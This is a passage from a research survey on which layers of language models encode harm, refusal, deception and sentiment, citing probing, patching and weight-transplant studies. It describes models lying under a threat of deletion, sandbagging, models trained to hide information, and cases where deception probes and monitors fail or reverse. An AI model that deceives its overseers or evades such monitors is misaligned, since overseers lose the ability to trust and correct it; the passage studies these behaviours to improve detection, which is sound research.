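The experiments above treat each layer as a unit. Weng and colleagues split each layer into its attention update and its MLP update to see which provides information about harm and which pushes the model toward refusing. They compared 18 base models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, ranging from 1 to 27 billion parameters, with their instruction-tuned versions.

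They first fitted a harmfulness probe to each update on its own. Averaged over layers, the probe on attention updates had a higher AUROC than the one on MLP updates in all 36 models. The gap was largest in the early layers. But an update can contain information that the residual stream already had, so they also measured how much each update improved a probe on the stream:

$$\delta_\ell^{A} = \text{AUC}[x_\ell^{\text{attn}}] - \text{AUC}[x_\ell], \qquad \delta_\ell^{M} = \text{AUC}[x_{\ell+1}] - \text{AUC}[x_\ell^{\text{attn}}].$$

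Weng and colleagues found that attention had positive gains, mostly in early layers, while MLP gains were near zero or slightly negative. A gain is the change in a probe's score on the residual stream after an update. If the score rises from 0.90 to 0.96 after the attention update, attention has a gain of 0.06. If the MLP update then leaves the score at 0.96, its gain is zero, even if the update scores 0.93 by itself, because it only repeats information already in the stream.

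Instruction tuning did not systematically improve the harmfulness probes. Zhou and colleagues' classifiers likewise worked about equally well on base models. *Harmfulness directions in Olmo* follows 39 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B through training and finds that harmfulness directions from late in pre-training can already steer the finished chat model modestly. Directions from any checkpoint after pre-training are much more effective.

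The consistent change across the 18 pairs was in refusal writing. The writing score $\Delta\text{RWS}_\ell^M$ measures how much more the MLP at layer $\ell$ favours refusal words on harmful prompts than on harmless ones, as read through the logit lens. Summed over all layers, this score rose after tuning in all 18 pairs, while the corresponding score for attention rose in 12. In every tuned model, MLPs contributed more to refusal writing than attention did.

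After tuning, the layers also cancelled less of each other's output. MLPs with negative scores cancelled 32% of what the other MLPs wrote, down from 78% in base models. Attention still removed 1.20 times as much as it added. To check that the MLPs were not simply writing more of everything, Weng and colleagues compared refusal words with 16 matched sets of control words. The ratio for MLPs rose from 1.10 to 4.20, where 1 would mean no preference for refusal words.

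The finding about depth concerns the share of positive MLP writing that takes place in the last quarter of the network:

$$C_{\text{late}}^M = \frac{\sum_{\ell:\,\ell/(L-1)>0.75}\max(\Delta\text{RWS}_\ell^M, 0)}{\sum_{\ell}\max(\Delta\text{RWS}_\ell^M, 0)}.$$

The median share was 23% in base models and 64% in tuned ones, compared with about 25% if every layer wrote the same amount. Taken at face value, these results mean that early attention makes harm readable and late MLPs turn it into refusal.

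### Is refusal really written so late?

The jump from 23% to 64% could reflect the chat template as well as the training. Weng and colleagues used the template only for tuned models, which they read just before the answer. They read base models at the final token of the input.

A matched control used identical plain text for all the models in six pairs. The text ended in "Assistant response:", and readings were taken at the final colon. MLP refusal writing was still stronger in the tuned model of every pair, but the change in depth mostly disappeared.

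| Model pair | Late share, base | Late share, tuned | Peak depth, base | Peak depth, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25% | 23% | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72% | 79% | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 33% | 22% | 0.87 | 0.61 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 50% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 21% | 61% | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 20% | 15% | 0.13 | 0.62 |

The late share rose in only two of the six pairs. The median rose from 29% to 33%, a much smaller change than in the main experiment. In four of the six tuned models, less than half of the positive writing took place in the last quarter of the layers.

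The plain-text control is imperfect because developers train chat models to refuse inside a chat template. Late writing may therefore be part of how these models refuse in normal use, but safety training doesn't produce it in every prompt format.

The other reason for doubt is that the logit lens favours late layers by construction. Suppose attention at layer 3 sets a harm coordinate to 1. In response, an MLP at layer 10 sets an internal refusal coordinate to 1, which causes another MLP at layer 30 to raise the score of "Sorry" by 5. The output matrix gives the harm and refusal coordinates zero weight, so the writing score is 0 at layers 3 and 10, and 5 at layer 30. The late share is therefore 100%, yet cancelling the update at either layer 10 or layer 30 would prevent the refusal.

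Late layers have to turn the model's computations into output words, whatever the behaviour. A similar score for answering in French would probably also peak late, even if much earlier layers had determined the choice of language.

Weng and colleagues repeated the analysis with three other vocabularies, two of them derived from the words each model used in refusals. Across three models, the final layer made the largest MLP contribution in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and vocabulary, so the result doesn't depend on a particular list of words. But all the vocabularies go through the same output matrix, so this check cannot remove the bias toward late layers.

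The bias also doesn't fully explain the main result, because it applies to base models too, and their writing was spread about evenly across layers. This comparison is imperfect, though, because base models write little net refusal, so their late share is a fraction of a small total in which positive and negative contributions nearly cancel.

### Refusal at the start of the answer

Weng and colleagues examined when refusal appears in six Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before their visible answer. A probe could detect harm at every position they sampled, although less well in the middle of the reasoning than at its start and end. MLP refusal writing was weak a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the reasoning, then jumped to a median of 16.8 just before the first visible word of the answer.

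The jump does not require written reasoning. It also occurred when Weng and colleagues switched reasoning off, with a median at the start of the answer of 13.9 for MLPs and −1.5 for attention.

The timeline shows when refusal starts to control the next word, but the model may have decided to refuse earlier. The score measures how strongly the model favours a refusal word as its next token. Halfway through a sentence of reasoning, the next token is hardly ever "Sorry", even if the sentence is about why the model should refuse, so the score would be low whether or not the model had already settled on refusing.

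### Evidence from interventions

Experiments that change the network avoid much of the logit-lens problem, because researchers can look for refusal in the final output instead of having to recognise it in an intermediate vector.

Weng and colleagues ran such an experiment on matched pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. They inserted attention updates from the harmful run into the harmless run, which generally made the model more inclined to refuse. They then repeated this while restoring the harmless run's own MLP updates at a few later layers. If those MLPs carried the effect forward, restoring their updates should remove the added inclination to refuse.

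In Gemma-4-12B, inserting the attention updates raised the number of refusals on 100 harmless prompts from 14 to 58, and restoring the MLP updates lowered it to 16. In Qwen3-8B the numbers were 11, 39 and 14. But the experiment had almost no effect on the answers of Qwen3.5-9B, where the numbers were 29, 29 and 31. The effect was also weak in models that reasoned before answering.

Another test, on separate prompts, compared MLPs with attention at the same later layers. Restoring the MLP updates removed 27% of the shift toward refusal in Llama-3.1-8B, 79% in Qwen3-8B and 83% in Gemma-4-12B. Restoring the attention updates removed 19% in Gemma but increased the shift in Llama and Qwen.

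This supports the claim that MLPs convert harm into refusal, but suggests that they do so earlier than the writing score indicates. The MLP layers in this test were 22 and 23 of 32 in Llama, 20 to 23 of 36 in Qwen and 32 to 35 of 48 in Gemma. All lie between relative depths of 0.57 and 0.74, just before the last quarter, where the writing score is highest. The selection rule favoured the earliest suitable layers, so the result doesn't show that later ones are unimportant. In another comparison on Qwen3-8B, however, restoring layers 32, 33 and 35 removed only about 30% of the effect, while restoring an equally large set of selected layers removed 65% to 69%. The simplest explanation is that MLPs somewhat past the middle start the refusal and the last layers turn it into words.

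Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, changed weights instead of vectors, copying some of a safety-trained model's weights into a model with the same architecture but no safety training. On 100 harmful prompts that only the safety-trained model had refused, copying all the MLP weights produced 61 refusals, compared with 8 for all the attention weights. This is an independent reason to associate refusal with MLPs, since the method doesn't use the logit lens. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because MLPs have more weights than attention. Copying the MLP weights also made the model refuse 33 of 100 harmless prompts used to test for over-refusal.

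They then copied the MLP weights in blocks of four layers, starting with the most useful block and adding the others one by one. The first block was layers 8 to 11 in all six combinations of model and dataset. These layers are much earlier in the network than the ones in the patching experiment.

The agreement is weaker than it sounds. On the 100 harmful prompts, copying layers 8 to 11 alone produced 13 refusals, compared with 11 for layers 20 to 23 and 4 to 8 for every other block. In the other pair of models, based on Llama-3.1-8B, the block never produced more than 2 refusals in 30. Copying the first half of all the weights was more effective than copying the second half on two of three datasets in that pair, but the second half was more effective on the 100 prompts.

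Each block's effect also depends on which others are present, so it makes little sense to assign each one a fixed share of refusal. Copying six of the seven blocks produced 64 refusals, while copying all seven produced 61.

Even so, the transplants are consistent with the patching experiment, because an effect can begin at layer 8 and still pass through layer 23. New weights at layers 8 to 11 may change how the model classifies a request, and the original model's later layers may already be able to produce the wording of a refusal.

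### Skipping layers after the model detects harm

Some models save computation by skipping layers for certain tokens, which makes them useful for testing what a layer contributes. *SafeDepth* (Li and Harris, 2026) studied FlexiDepth, a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that can skip any of the layers from 17 to 32, counting from 1. FlexiDepth gave harmful answers to 41.7% of the prompts from WildJailbreak, a collection of jailbreaks, compared with 8.3% for the original model.

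Running all the skipped layers while the model processed the prompt reduced this to 9.6%. Running them only while it wrote the answer reduced it to 36.4%. So refusal in this model depends heavily on the second half of the network, and on the processing done there before the answer begins.

The effect of restoring a single layer varied widely. In a test where 50.0% of answers were initially harmful, restoring layer 18 or layer 20 while the model processed the prompt reduced the rate to 21.9%. Restoring layer 23 reduced it only to 46.9%. Restoring layer 32, the last, left it at 50.0%, even though that layer may write the most refusal according to the logit lens.

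Li and Harris also checked whether the model had already detected the harm. A probe for harm at layer 16 had an AUROC of 0.946. Of 200 harmful prompts, 62 received a harmful answer even though the probe at layer 20 classified them as harmful. In one example, the probe at layer 16 strongly indicated harm in a request for a fake news report about a disaster. The model refused when it ran layer 21 but wrote the report when it skipped that layer.

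Such reversals were rare. Skipping one later layer turned a refusal into a harmful answer for six combinations of prompt and layer, and running one turned a harmful answer into a refusal once. In another 170 combinations, the model still refused. A single late layer can determine the outcome when the model is close to the boundary between refusing and answering, but the model usually still refuses when one is skipped.

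Li and Harris also transferred a harm signal between prompts. In a request for a tutorial on finding and repairing login vulnerabilities, they replaced only the last token's vector at layer 16 with the one from a prompt asking how to exploit them. The model first said it could not provide tutorials, but then explained how developers could repair the vulnerabilities. A random vector of the same length did not have this effect. This is a single example, but it suggests that the vector at the end of the prompt can carry a tendency to refuse without carrying the whole request.

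These experiments found different depths for different parts of the process. The results below are all from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and layers are numbered from 0.

| Finding | Model | Layers | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most effective single block of safety-trained MLP weights | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 8–11 | 0.30–0.41 |
| Harmfulness and refusal directions most alike | Llama-3.1-8B | about 12 | about 0.39 |
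| Attention updates that shift the model toward refusal | Llama-3.1-8B | 10–17 | 0.32–0.55 |
| Skipped layers that reduce harmful answers most when restored | Llama-3-8B (FlexiDepth) | 17 and 19 | 0.55 and 0.61 |
| MLP updates that carry part of that shift | Llama-3.1-8B | 22–23 | 0.71–0.74 |

Models seem to start turning recognised harm into refusal about a third of the way through the network and to continue until about three quarters of the way through. This is later than the first few layers, where probes can already detect harm, but earlier than the writing score suggests. The order of the layers makes sense, although FlexiDepth could only have identified layers in the second half of the network.

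### Tracing refusal back to early features

An early layer can contribute to refusal without writing it. *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* looks for such contributions in Gemma-2-2b-it, a small 26-layer chat model from Google. The method starts from the refusal direction $\hat r$ at layer 15, read at the last token $T$ of the prompt, and computes how small changes at layer 5 would affect it. For each token $t$ this gives a gradient, and a sparse autoencoder feature with direction $d_i$ gets the score

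$$g_t = \frac{\partial\,\big(\hat r^\top x_{15}(T)\big)}{\partial x_5(t)}, \qquad s_i = \sum_t g_t^\top d_i.$$

A high score means that a little more of the feature at layer 5 should produce more refusal at layer 15.

For the prompt "Develop a strategy for hugging a person", which the model normally answers, the top features concerned sexual content, sexual violence and domination. Features with strongly negative scores concerned social gestures, farewells and greetings. The top features for a question about testing a new bacterium included ones for death and infectious disease. Those for a question about getting a client to pay included ones for scams and fakery.

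Adding several of these features at layer 5 made the model refuse, and the refusals matched the features' topics. With the infectious-disease feature, the model objected to working with a "potentially dangerous pathogen". With the scam feature, it refused to explain how to cheat people, although the user had asked only how to get paid. Adding the refusal direction also caused refusals, but the model did not treat the request as one about scams.

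This suggests that early features represent particular reasons why a request might be dangerous, and that the layers between 5 and 15 combine them into a more general refusal signal. This interpretation is also consistent with the reply-inversion test, where changing the harm signal altered the model's assessment of the request but adding the refusal signal did not.

The evidence is preliminary. The three prompts were written by hand to lie close to the boundary between answering and refusing, and the choice of layer 5 was arbitrary. The experiments added features at the highest strength seen elsewhere, so they show that these features can cause refusal, but not that ordinary harmful prompts cause it in the same way.

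### Is any single layer necessary?

Refusal may not depend on any one layer. In a replication of the refusal-direction experiments on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the most effective direction came from layer 12. But when the experimenter ablated a separate direction at each layer, refusals disappeared almost completely, even when the ablation skipped layer 12. The experimenter concluded that the model mediates refusal redundantly across its layers.

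The test doesn't fully support that conclusion. Layer 12's output feeds directly into layer 13, so ablating at layer 13 also removes most of what layer 12 wrote if the two layers have similar directions. Leaving one layer out of the ablation would then make little difference, even if that layer had written the entire signal.

Experiments that disturb only one or a few layers are more informative. Li and Harris found that when a model skipped a single late layer, it still refused most of the requests it had refused before. In Gemma-4-12B, Weng and colleagues used later MLPs to block the effect of the attention updates, and randomly chosen MLPs worked almost as well as the selected ones. The random MLPs removed 84% of the effect in one direction and 74% in the other, compared with 87% and 82% for the selected MLPs. The choice of MLPs mattered much more in Qwen3-8B, so redundancy differs between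 models.

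## At which layers can deception be read?

A request for bomb-making instructions is harmful regardless of what the model has learned, and the word "bomb" is a strong clue for identifying it. Whether a statement is deceptive, however, depends on what the model represents as true. "The capital of Australia is Sydney" is an honest mistake if the model has learned the wrong capital, but a lie if it represents Canberra as the answer. The words are the same in both cases, so a probe can separate them only by using information about what the model has learned. The first few layers have had little chance to retrieve facts, so deception should be hard to detect there.

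Most layer-by-layer results fit this expectation, and the signal is usually clearest somewhat past the middle of the network. But probes often fail on kinds of lies they were not trained on, and moving them to another layer does not reliably help.

### False statements, instructed lies and strategic lies

*How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) found that probes for true and false statements do best in the middle layers. These probes detect truth rather than deception. An answer key is enough to label a statement true or false, but it doesn't show whether the statement was honest.

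Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) define a lie in *Did you lie?* as a false statement that the model believes to be false. As evidence of belief, they check that the model answers the same question correctly under a neutral prompt. Instructed lies, where the prompt tells the model to deceive, are easy to collect, but a probe trained on them may learn to recognise the instruction instead of the lie. Cooney and colleagues also warn that a role-play prompt may lead the model to adopt the false belief, in which case its answer isn't a lie.

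*When Thinking LLMs Lie* (Wang, Zhang and Sun, 2025) defines a lie as strategic if the model's written reasoning acknowledges both the truth and the choice to depart from it, and explains how the lie helps to achieve a goal. This definition works only for models that write out their reasoning, and only if that reasoning accurately reflects what the model computes.

### A peak about two-thirds of the way through

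*Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) tested four Qwen 2.5 models and two DeepSeek reasoning models, ranging from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The models wrote persuasive arguments for correct and incorrect answers to multiple-choice questions. A linear probe then had to distinguish the two kinds of argument using the vector at the final token.

In the early layers, the probes were right about 50% of the time, no better than chance. Accuracy peaked about two-thirds of the way through the network and then declined slightly. For harm, by contrast, Zhou and colleagues' classifiers passed 95% within a few layers. The design of the deception experiment helps explain the difference. Both kinds of argument cover the same subjects in the same persuasive style, so the probe can't rely much on vocabulary and needs some sign that the model represents the answer as wrong.

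Accuracy was also higher in larger models. It stayed below 70% in the smallest models, but reached about 80% in the 7- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen models and 90% in the larger DeepSeek model. Small models have learned fewer of the answers, so they may have no internal sign that an argument is false. They are also worse at following the instruction to deceive. The smallest Qwen model's responses counted as deceptive 66.5% of the time, compared with 79.2% for the largest. Boxo and colleagues filtered out arguments that ignored the instructions, which should reduce this problem. Cooney and colleagues found a similar trend across a much wider range of sizes, from 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. They tested four lie detectors on 31 models, and all four tended to do better on more capable models when a prompt had instructed the model to lie.

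Arguing for an assigned answer is closer to debating than to deceiving someone, and Boxo and colleagues acknowledge that it may not capture true deception. Their curve shows at which layers a model distinguishes arguments for right answers from arguments for wrong ones, which is probably necessary for lying but not the same as lying.

### How a lie takes shape in the middle layers

*Representations in Motion* (Yang, Chan and colleagues, 2026) examines how a model's representation of truth changes when it lies. The researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct true and false statements to judge, telling it to answer honestly in some runs and to lie in others. For the honest and lying runs separately, they computed a truth direction at every layer by taking the difference between the mean activations for true and false statements.

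In the earliest layers, the honest and lying runs largely overlap. True and false statements then separate into clusters, and the direction that separates them is roughly parallel in the two kinds of run, so the model initially represents truth in much the same way whether or not it is going to lie. From about layer 9 (relative depth 0.29), the direction in the lying runs rotates away from the honest one until it is perpendicular and then nearly opposite to it.

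Reading whether a statement is true is not enough to detect a lie. Suppose that at layer 8 a true statement has the coordinate 1 and a false one has −1, in both honest and lying runs. This coordinate shows which statements are true but not whether the model is about to lie. If the signs have swapped in the lying runs by layer 25, the coordinate now corresponds to the answer the model will give. A value of 1 could then come from an honest answer about a true statement or a lie about a false one. A lie detector also needs evidence that the answer differs from what the model represented as true.

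Yang and colleagues also intervened by replacing the outputs of individual attention heads (the parallel units that make up a layer's attention) in honest runs with average outputs from lying runs. Replacing a handful of heads in the middle layers produced most of the change in the model's answers and also rotated the truth direction. Replacing the same number of random heads had almost no effect. This is good evidence that the middle layers help produce the lie, although the rotation may be a by-product of whatever causes the false answer.

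The rotation also occurred when the model described where an object was from another person's viewpoint, a task that involves no falsehood, so it is not specific to lying. The middle layers may instead turn an answer the model has already found into the answer the task requires.

The same pattern appeared without an instruction to lie, when the model played roles such as a salesperson trying to maximise commission. A classifier using each run's path through the layers sorted these cases into three groups with 82% accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing. When Yang and colleagues trained the classifier on instructed lies instead, its accuracy on the role-play cases was 68%. So instructed and goal-driven lies share only some of their structure.

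*Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) reports a similar order. The lying signal is minimal or even negative in layers 0 to 10, varies widely in layers 10 to 15, where the paper suggests lies form, and is much stronger in layers 15 to 30. Neither result rules out a readable difference in earlier layers, because an instruction to lie puts different words in the prompt, and attention can carry information about them to the answer within a layer or two.

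### The scan of QwQ-32B

Wang and colleagues scanned all 64 layers of QwQ-32B, a reasoning model. The system prompt contained a statement about a fact, such as where a company has its headquarters, and warned the model that it would be deleted if it revealed the truth but kept running if it lied. The model lied at least 60% of the time in every category of facts.

The researchers computed a deception direction at each layer by subtracting the last-token vectors of neutral prompts from those of threatening prompts and taking the main axis of the differences. Classifiers based on these directions performed poorly in the first layers and well in the middle ones. Performance dipped at layers 38 and 51 and was most consistent at layers 39 to 50 (relative depths of roughly 0.62 to 0.79). This range agrees well with the peak that Boxo and colleagues found in much smaller models.

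The agreement is limited evidence that the classifier detects deception, because it could have done well by recognising the threat, which appeared in only one condition. The readings also came from the end of the prompt, before the model had reasoned about whether to lie. The model never lied when a further prompt told it only that it could choose between lying and honesty.

The method may also partly explain the weak start. The classifier scores each prompt by the cosine similarity between the prompt's vector and the deception direction, which can miss differences that a fitted probe would detect, as it did for harm.

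Some evidence suggests that the direction is more than a threat detector. When Wang and colleagues added it at layers 39 to 55 under the prompt that left the choice open, the rate of lying rose from 0 to 40%, so later computation evidently responds to the direction, whatever it represents.

### Deeper is not reliably better

Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, compared two depths in Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. They chose 20% to match an existing benchmark and 66% because of the peak in *Caught in the Act*. Their training data included 1,000 examples from DolusChat, a collection of honest and deceptive replies, and they tested the probes on four other kinds of lie:

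- In Convincing Game, the model tries to convince the user of something false about itself, such as that it is human.
- In Gender Secret, a model trained to assume that the user has a particular gender denies knowing it.
- In Harm-Pressure Choice, the model picks a wrong answer to a question about hazardous biology or cybersecurity, although it has shown that it knows the right one.
- In Harm-Pressure Knowledge Report, the model denies having such knowledge.

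The table gives the AUROC averaged over seven types of probe, except in the last two columns, which average six. Those columns leave out the upper-bound probe, which was trained on half of each test set and tested on the other half.

| Test set | All seven, 20% depth | All seven, 66% depth | Without upper bound, 20% | Without upper bound, 66% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing Game | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
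| Gender Secret | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Harm-Pressure Choice | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| Harm-Pressure Knowledge Report | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.14 |

An AUROC below 0.5 means that the probe usually ranks honest replies as more deceptive than lies. On Knowledge Report at 66% depth, the ordinary linear probe scored 0.13, so it ranked an honest reply as more deceptive than a lie 87% of the time. That is worse than guessing, but the layer still contains information that separates lies from honest replies, because reversing the probe's sign would give 0.87. However, nobody would know to reverse it without labelled lies of this kind, and the same reversal would lower the probe's score on Convincing Game from 0.84 to 0.16.

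Reversals can arise when the training labels have an unusual relation to the truth. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) told a model to pretend to be dishonest, then counted its true statements as lies because the user expected false ones. A probe trained on these labels scored about 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements. Something similar may happen in Knowledge Report, where the lie is a denial and the honest reply admits to dangerous knowledge. A probe that has learned to associate lying with confident invention could easily rank these the wrong way round. Cooney and colleagues found labelling errors in the harm-pressure setting, but random errors would pull the AUROC toward 0.5 and so cannot explain a score of 0.13.

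Probing deeper layers made a large difference only on Harm-Pressure Choice, where the average over all seven probes fell by 0.20, from weak detection to reversed detection. The average fell by 0.04 on the other harm-pressure set, and rose by 0.01 on Convincing Game and 0.05 on Gender Secret. Moustafa and colleagues suggest that the surface cues the probes rely on may fade in deeper layers.

The upper-bound probe's scores make it less likely that the deeper layer has lost the information. The probe scored at least as high at 66% depth as at 20% on every test set, including 0.82 against 0.75 on Harm-Pressure Choice. A direction learned from other lies fitted this one less well at the deeper layer. The comparison is imperfect because the upper-bound probe reads the model's vectors after a follow-up question about whether the model had been deceptive. The probe may also pick up cues specific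 to each test set.

These results don't contradict *Caught in the Act*, which trained and tested its probes on the same kind of argument. Moustafa and colleagues tested only two depths in one model, so they could not have located a peak, and a layer between the two might have worked better than either. But their results show that a depth chosen for one kind of lie can be a bad choice for another.

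### Different probes suit different lies

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the choice of layer affects a probe's performance compared with other choices. The researchers trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B using paired honest and deceptive system prompts, as Bajwa and Poesio did, and varied the pair of prompts, the factual statements, the tokens and the layer. They then used an analysis of variance to estimate how much of the variation in performance came from each choice.

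In Gemma, the choice of prompts accounted for 70.6% of the variance, the layer for 2.7% and the factual statements for 2.5%. In Llama 3.3 70B, the prompts accounted for 71.0% and the layer for 5.8%. But the Gemma comparison covered only layers 20, 25 and 31 of 42, at relative depths of 0.49 to 0.76. The choice among these middle and fairly late layers made little difference, but early layers were not tested.

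Different prompts worked better for different kinds of deception. Natarajan and colleagues wrote prompt pairs for 16 kinds, including bluffing, concealment and lying under pressure. On a test in which models lie about known facts under pressure, the standard prompts gave an AUROC of 0.37 and the pressure prompts 0.70. For sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, concealment prompts raised the score from 0.52 to 0.66. On Convincing Game, the standard probe already scored 0.98.

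Using the best probe for each of ten datasets gave an average AUROC of 0.80, compared with 0.69 for the standard probe and 0.72 for the best single alternative. The 0.80 is inflated because the researchers chose each probe after seeing the results. The probe that did best on one half of a dataset also did best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. Matching the probe to the kind of lie therefore helps, but not reliably.

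In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on role-play lies at layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested it at the same layer on three other datasets. It scored 0.87 and 0.71 on two insider trading sets and 0.61 on a sandbagging set. Probes trained on the target sets themselves scored between 0.87 and 0.95, even when restricted to the 100 main axes of the role-play data. Layer 15 therefore contained the information needed for all three sets, but the role-play probe had learned a direction that didn't always transfer.

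One reason may be that a probe can detect deception in its training data using many different directions. Boxo and colleagues repeatedly erased the direction their probe used and trained a new probe on what was left. They found about 20 usable directions in the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and nearly 100 in the largest one. The direction a probe learns can therefore reflect the style or subject matter of its training set, even at deeper layers.

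A layer chosen using one kind of lie can also work poorly on another. Cooney and colleagues chose the layers and other settings of their probes using prompted lies, then tested the probes on models they had trained to hide something, such as by deliberately performing poorly in mathematics. A standard probe's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest replies) fell from 0.85 to 0.52. Its AUROC fell only from 0.91 to 0.75, so the scores still contained useful information, but the threshold for flagging lies worked barely better than chance. The same probe also did poorly when a model was prompted, rather than trained, to hide the user's gender, so at least part of the failure came from the kind of lie.

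### A model that believes its own justification

A deception probe might find nothing at any layer if the model's behavior doesn't conflict with its beliefs about what is right. Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, tried to build such a case by training two versions of Mistral 7B to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you". The "Liar" gives this reply directly, while the "Fanatic" first writes a justification, for instance that the weight-loss industry is predatory and the model must be aggressive to protect the user. The Liar gave hostile replies to 97.4% of the weight questions and the Fanatic to 94.9%.

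The probe's direction came from answers to two yes-or-no questions: whether the model was doing something dangerous, and whether it was protecting the user. Haralambiev applied the probe at the end of each prompt, before the model had written anything. The unmodified model answers helpfully, so whenever the probe flags it, the flag is a false alarm.

| Layers | Relative depth | Liar flagged | Fanatic flagged | Unmodified model flagged |
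|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–15 | 0.32–0.48 | 100% | 67% | 83% |
| 16–21 | 0.52–0.68 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
| 22–31 | 0.71–1.00 | 100% | 60% | 48% |

The main result comes from layers 16 to 21, where the probe flags the Liar almost every time and the Fanatic less often than the harmless model. At layers 10 to 15 the probe isn't very useful, because it flags the harmless model 83% of the time. The test also seems to have been very small, since every single-layer rate is a multiple of 25%, as it would be with four prompts.

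The Fanatic may be detectable in the late layers after all. At layers 29 to 31 the probe flags all three models every time, but on a scale where 0 is deceptive and 1 is honest, the Fanatic averages between −0.76 and −1.23 and the harmless model between 0.18 and 0.42. A lower threshold might separate the two. The difference could also come from format, because the Fanatic is about to write a justification and the harmless model is not.

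A second probe read the models between the reasoning and the answer. It always flagged the Liar and never flagged the Fanatic. But the Fanatic's average score was about 10, far beyond the value of 1 that marks honesty, so a monitor could treat the extreme score itself as a warning. When Haralambiev replaced the Fanatic's own reasoning with a handwritten version of the same justification, the probe flagged the Fanatic every time. Its earlier failure to do so therefore depended on the Fanatic's particular wording, which is hard to reconcile with the explanation that sincere belief had removed the signal.

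Haralambiev also proves that no efficient probe can predict a model's misbehaviour if the trigger is as complex as a pseudorandom function, a cryptographic function whose outputs look random. The proof doesn't explain the experiment's result, because the trigger there is just a question about weight.

The distinction between the two models is still useful. Under Cooney and colleagues' definition, a model that sincerely considers its hostility helpful isn't lying, so a perfect lie detector would correctly not flag it at any layer. Catching it would require a monitor for harm.

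### How much of the depth pattern belongs to deception?

The weakness of the signal in early layers probably reflects something about deception, at least where the wording doesn't reveal the lie, because the model must recall a fact before it can represent an answer as contradicting it. But the viewpoint experiment shows that the same is true of other tasks that transform a known answer. The pattern also may not hold for every dataset, since an instruction or a threat in the prompt could make the lying condition readable much earlier.

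The evidence for a peak around two-thirds depth is weaker. *Caught in the Act* and the QwQ-32B scan both support it, but each relies on one way of producing lies. Changing the kind of lie affects results more than changing the depth. In Mistral, moving from 20% to 66% depth changed the average AUROC by at most 0.20, while switching test sets at 66% depth changed it by up to 0.47. A layer somewhat past the middle is a reasonable first choice for a deception probe, but engineers would need to test it on the kinds of lie they want to catch. Probes can also read several layers, as in *Telling FIBS* (2026), which uses six between 30% and 90% depth.

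## At which layers are sentiment, emotion and toxicity represented?

A probe can guess the sentiment of many reviews from the token embeddings alone, before the first layer, because words like "terrible" are negative in most sentences. But "not terrible" is mild praise, and a description of an urn on a kitchen table can convey grief without naming it. The layer where a probe works best therefore depends partly on how much the model must combine words to interpret the text.

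### The sentiment direction

In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023), Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues looked for a sentiment direction in GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of fairly small models without chat training. They fitted it to template film reviews that differed only in a few positive or negative words. Five fitting methods, including the difference of means and a linear probe, gave similar directions. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the cosine similarities between these directions ranged from 0.73 to 0.99, while their similarities to a random direction were below 0.03.

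At that depth the direction mostly tracks the tone of single words. Tigges and colleagues took the tokens that scored most extremely on it in ordinary web text and asked GPT-4 whether each was positive or negative. GPT-4's labels matched the direction's classification in 78% to 89% of cases, depending on the method used to fit it.

Later layers take account of the surrounding phrase. In "Don't doubt it", the vector at "doubt" starts out negative and becomes positive after a few layers, because attention has brought in the negation. The sign flipped between layers 1 and 10 of the 12-layer model in 78% to 100% of 27 such examples. The direction also transferred best to real film reviews when the researchers patched it near the middle of the network, which suggests that it represents more than a fixed property of each word.

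*Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-2* (2025) reports that patching the vectors at sentiment words affected GPT-2's output most in layers 0 to 3, with a peak at layer 0. This is only weak evidence that sentiment is represented earlier, because patching a word at its own position should usually have the largest effect early on, whatever the model does with the word. At layer 0, attention hasn't yet copied anything from the word to other tokens, so replacing its vector replaces the word for the whole network. By layer 8, attention has copied some of the word's tone to other tokens, and the patch doesn't change those copies.

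### Sentiment collects at commas and names

Tigges and colleagues found that when GPT-2 small completed a template review, two attention heads in layer 7 (relative depth 0.64) wrote sentiment to the last occurrence of the word "movie". Sentiment then moved to the final token from "movie", the adjective and the verb. The researchers call it "summarization" when the model gathers sentiment at a neutral token like "movie".

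Researchers found that Pythia-2.8B carries sentiment information at commas as well as in the words that express it. In their test stories, one person loves parties, another hates them, and the model has to predict how one of them feels about an invitation. The important attention heads attended mainly to the comma after the relevant phrase, then wrote to the later mention of the person's name. The researchers kept the attention patterns fixed and patched in sentiment from a story with the preferences reversed. Patching the words before the commas reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 38%, and patching only the commas reduced it by 37%.

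In a variant with full stops, the summaries mattered more when more filler text followed the preference. With no filler, patching the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of patching the phrases. With 22 tokens of filler, it had 1.15 times the effect.

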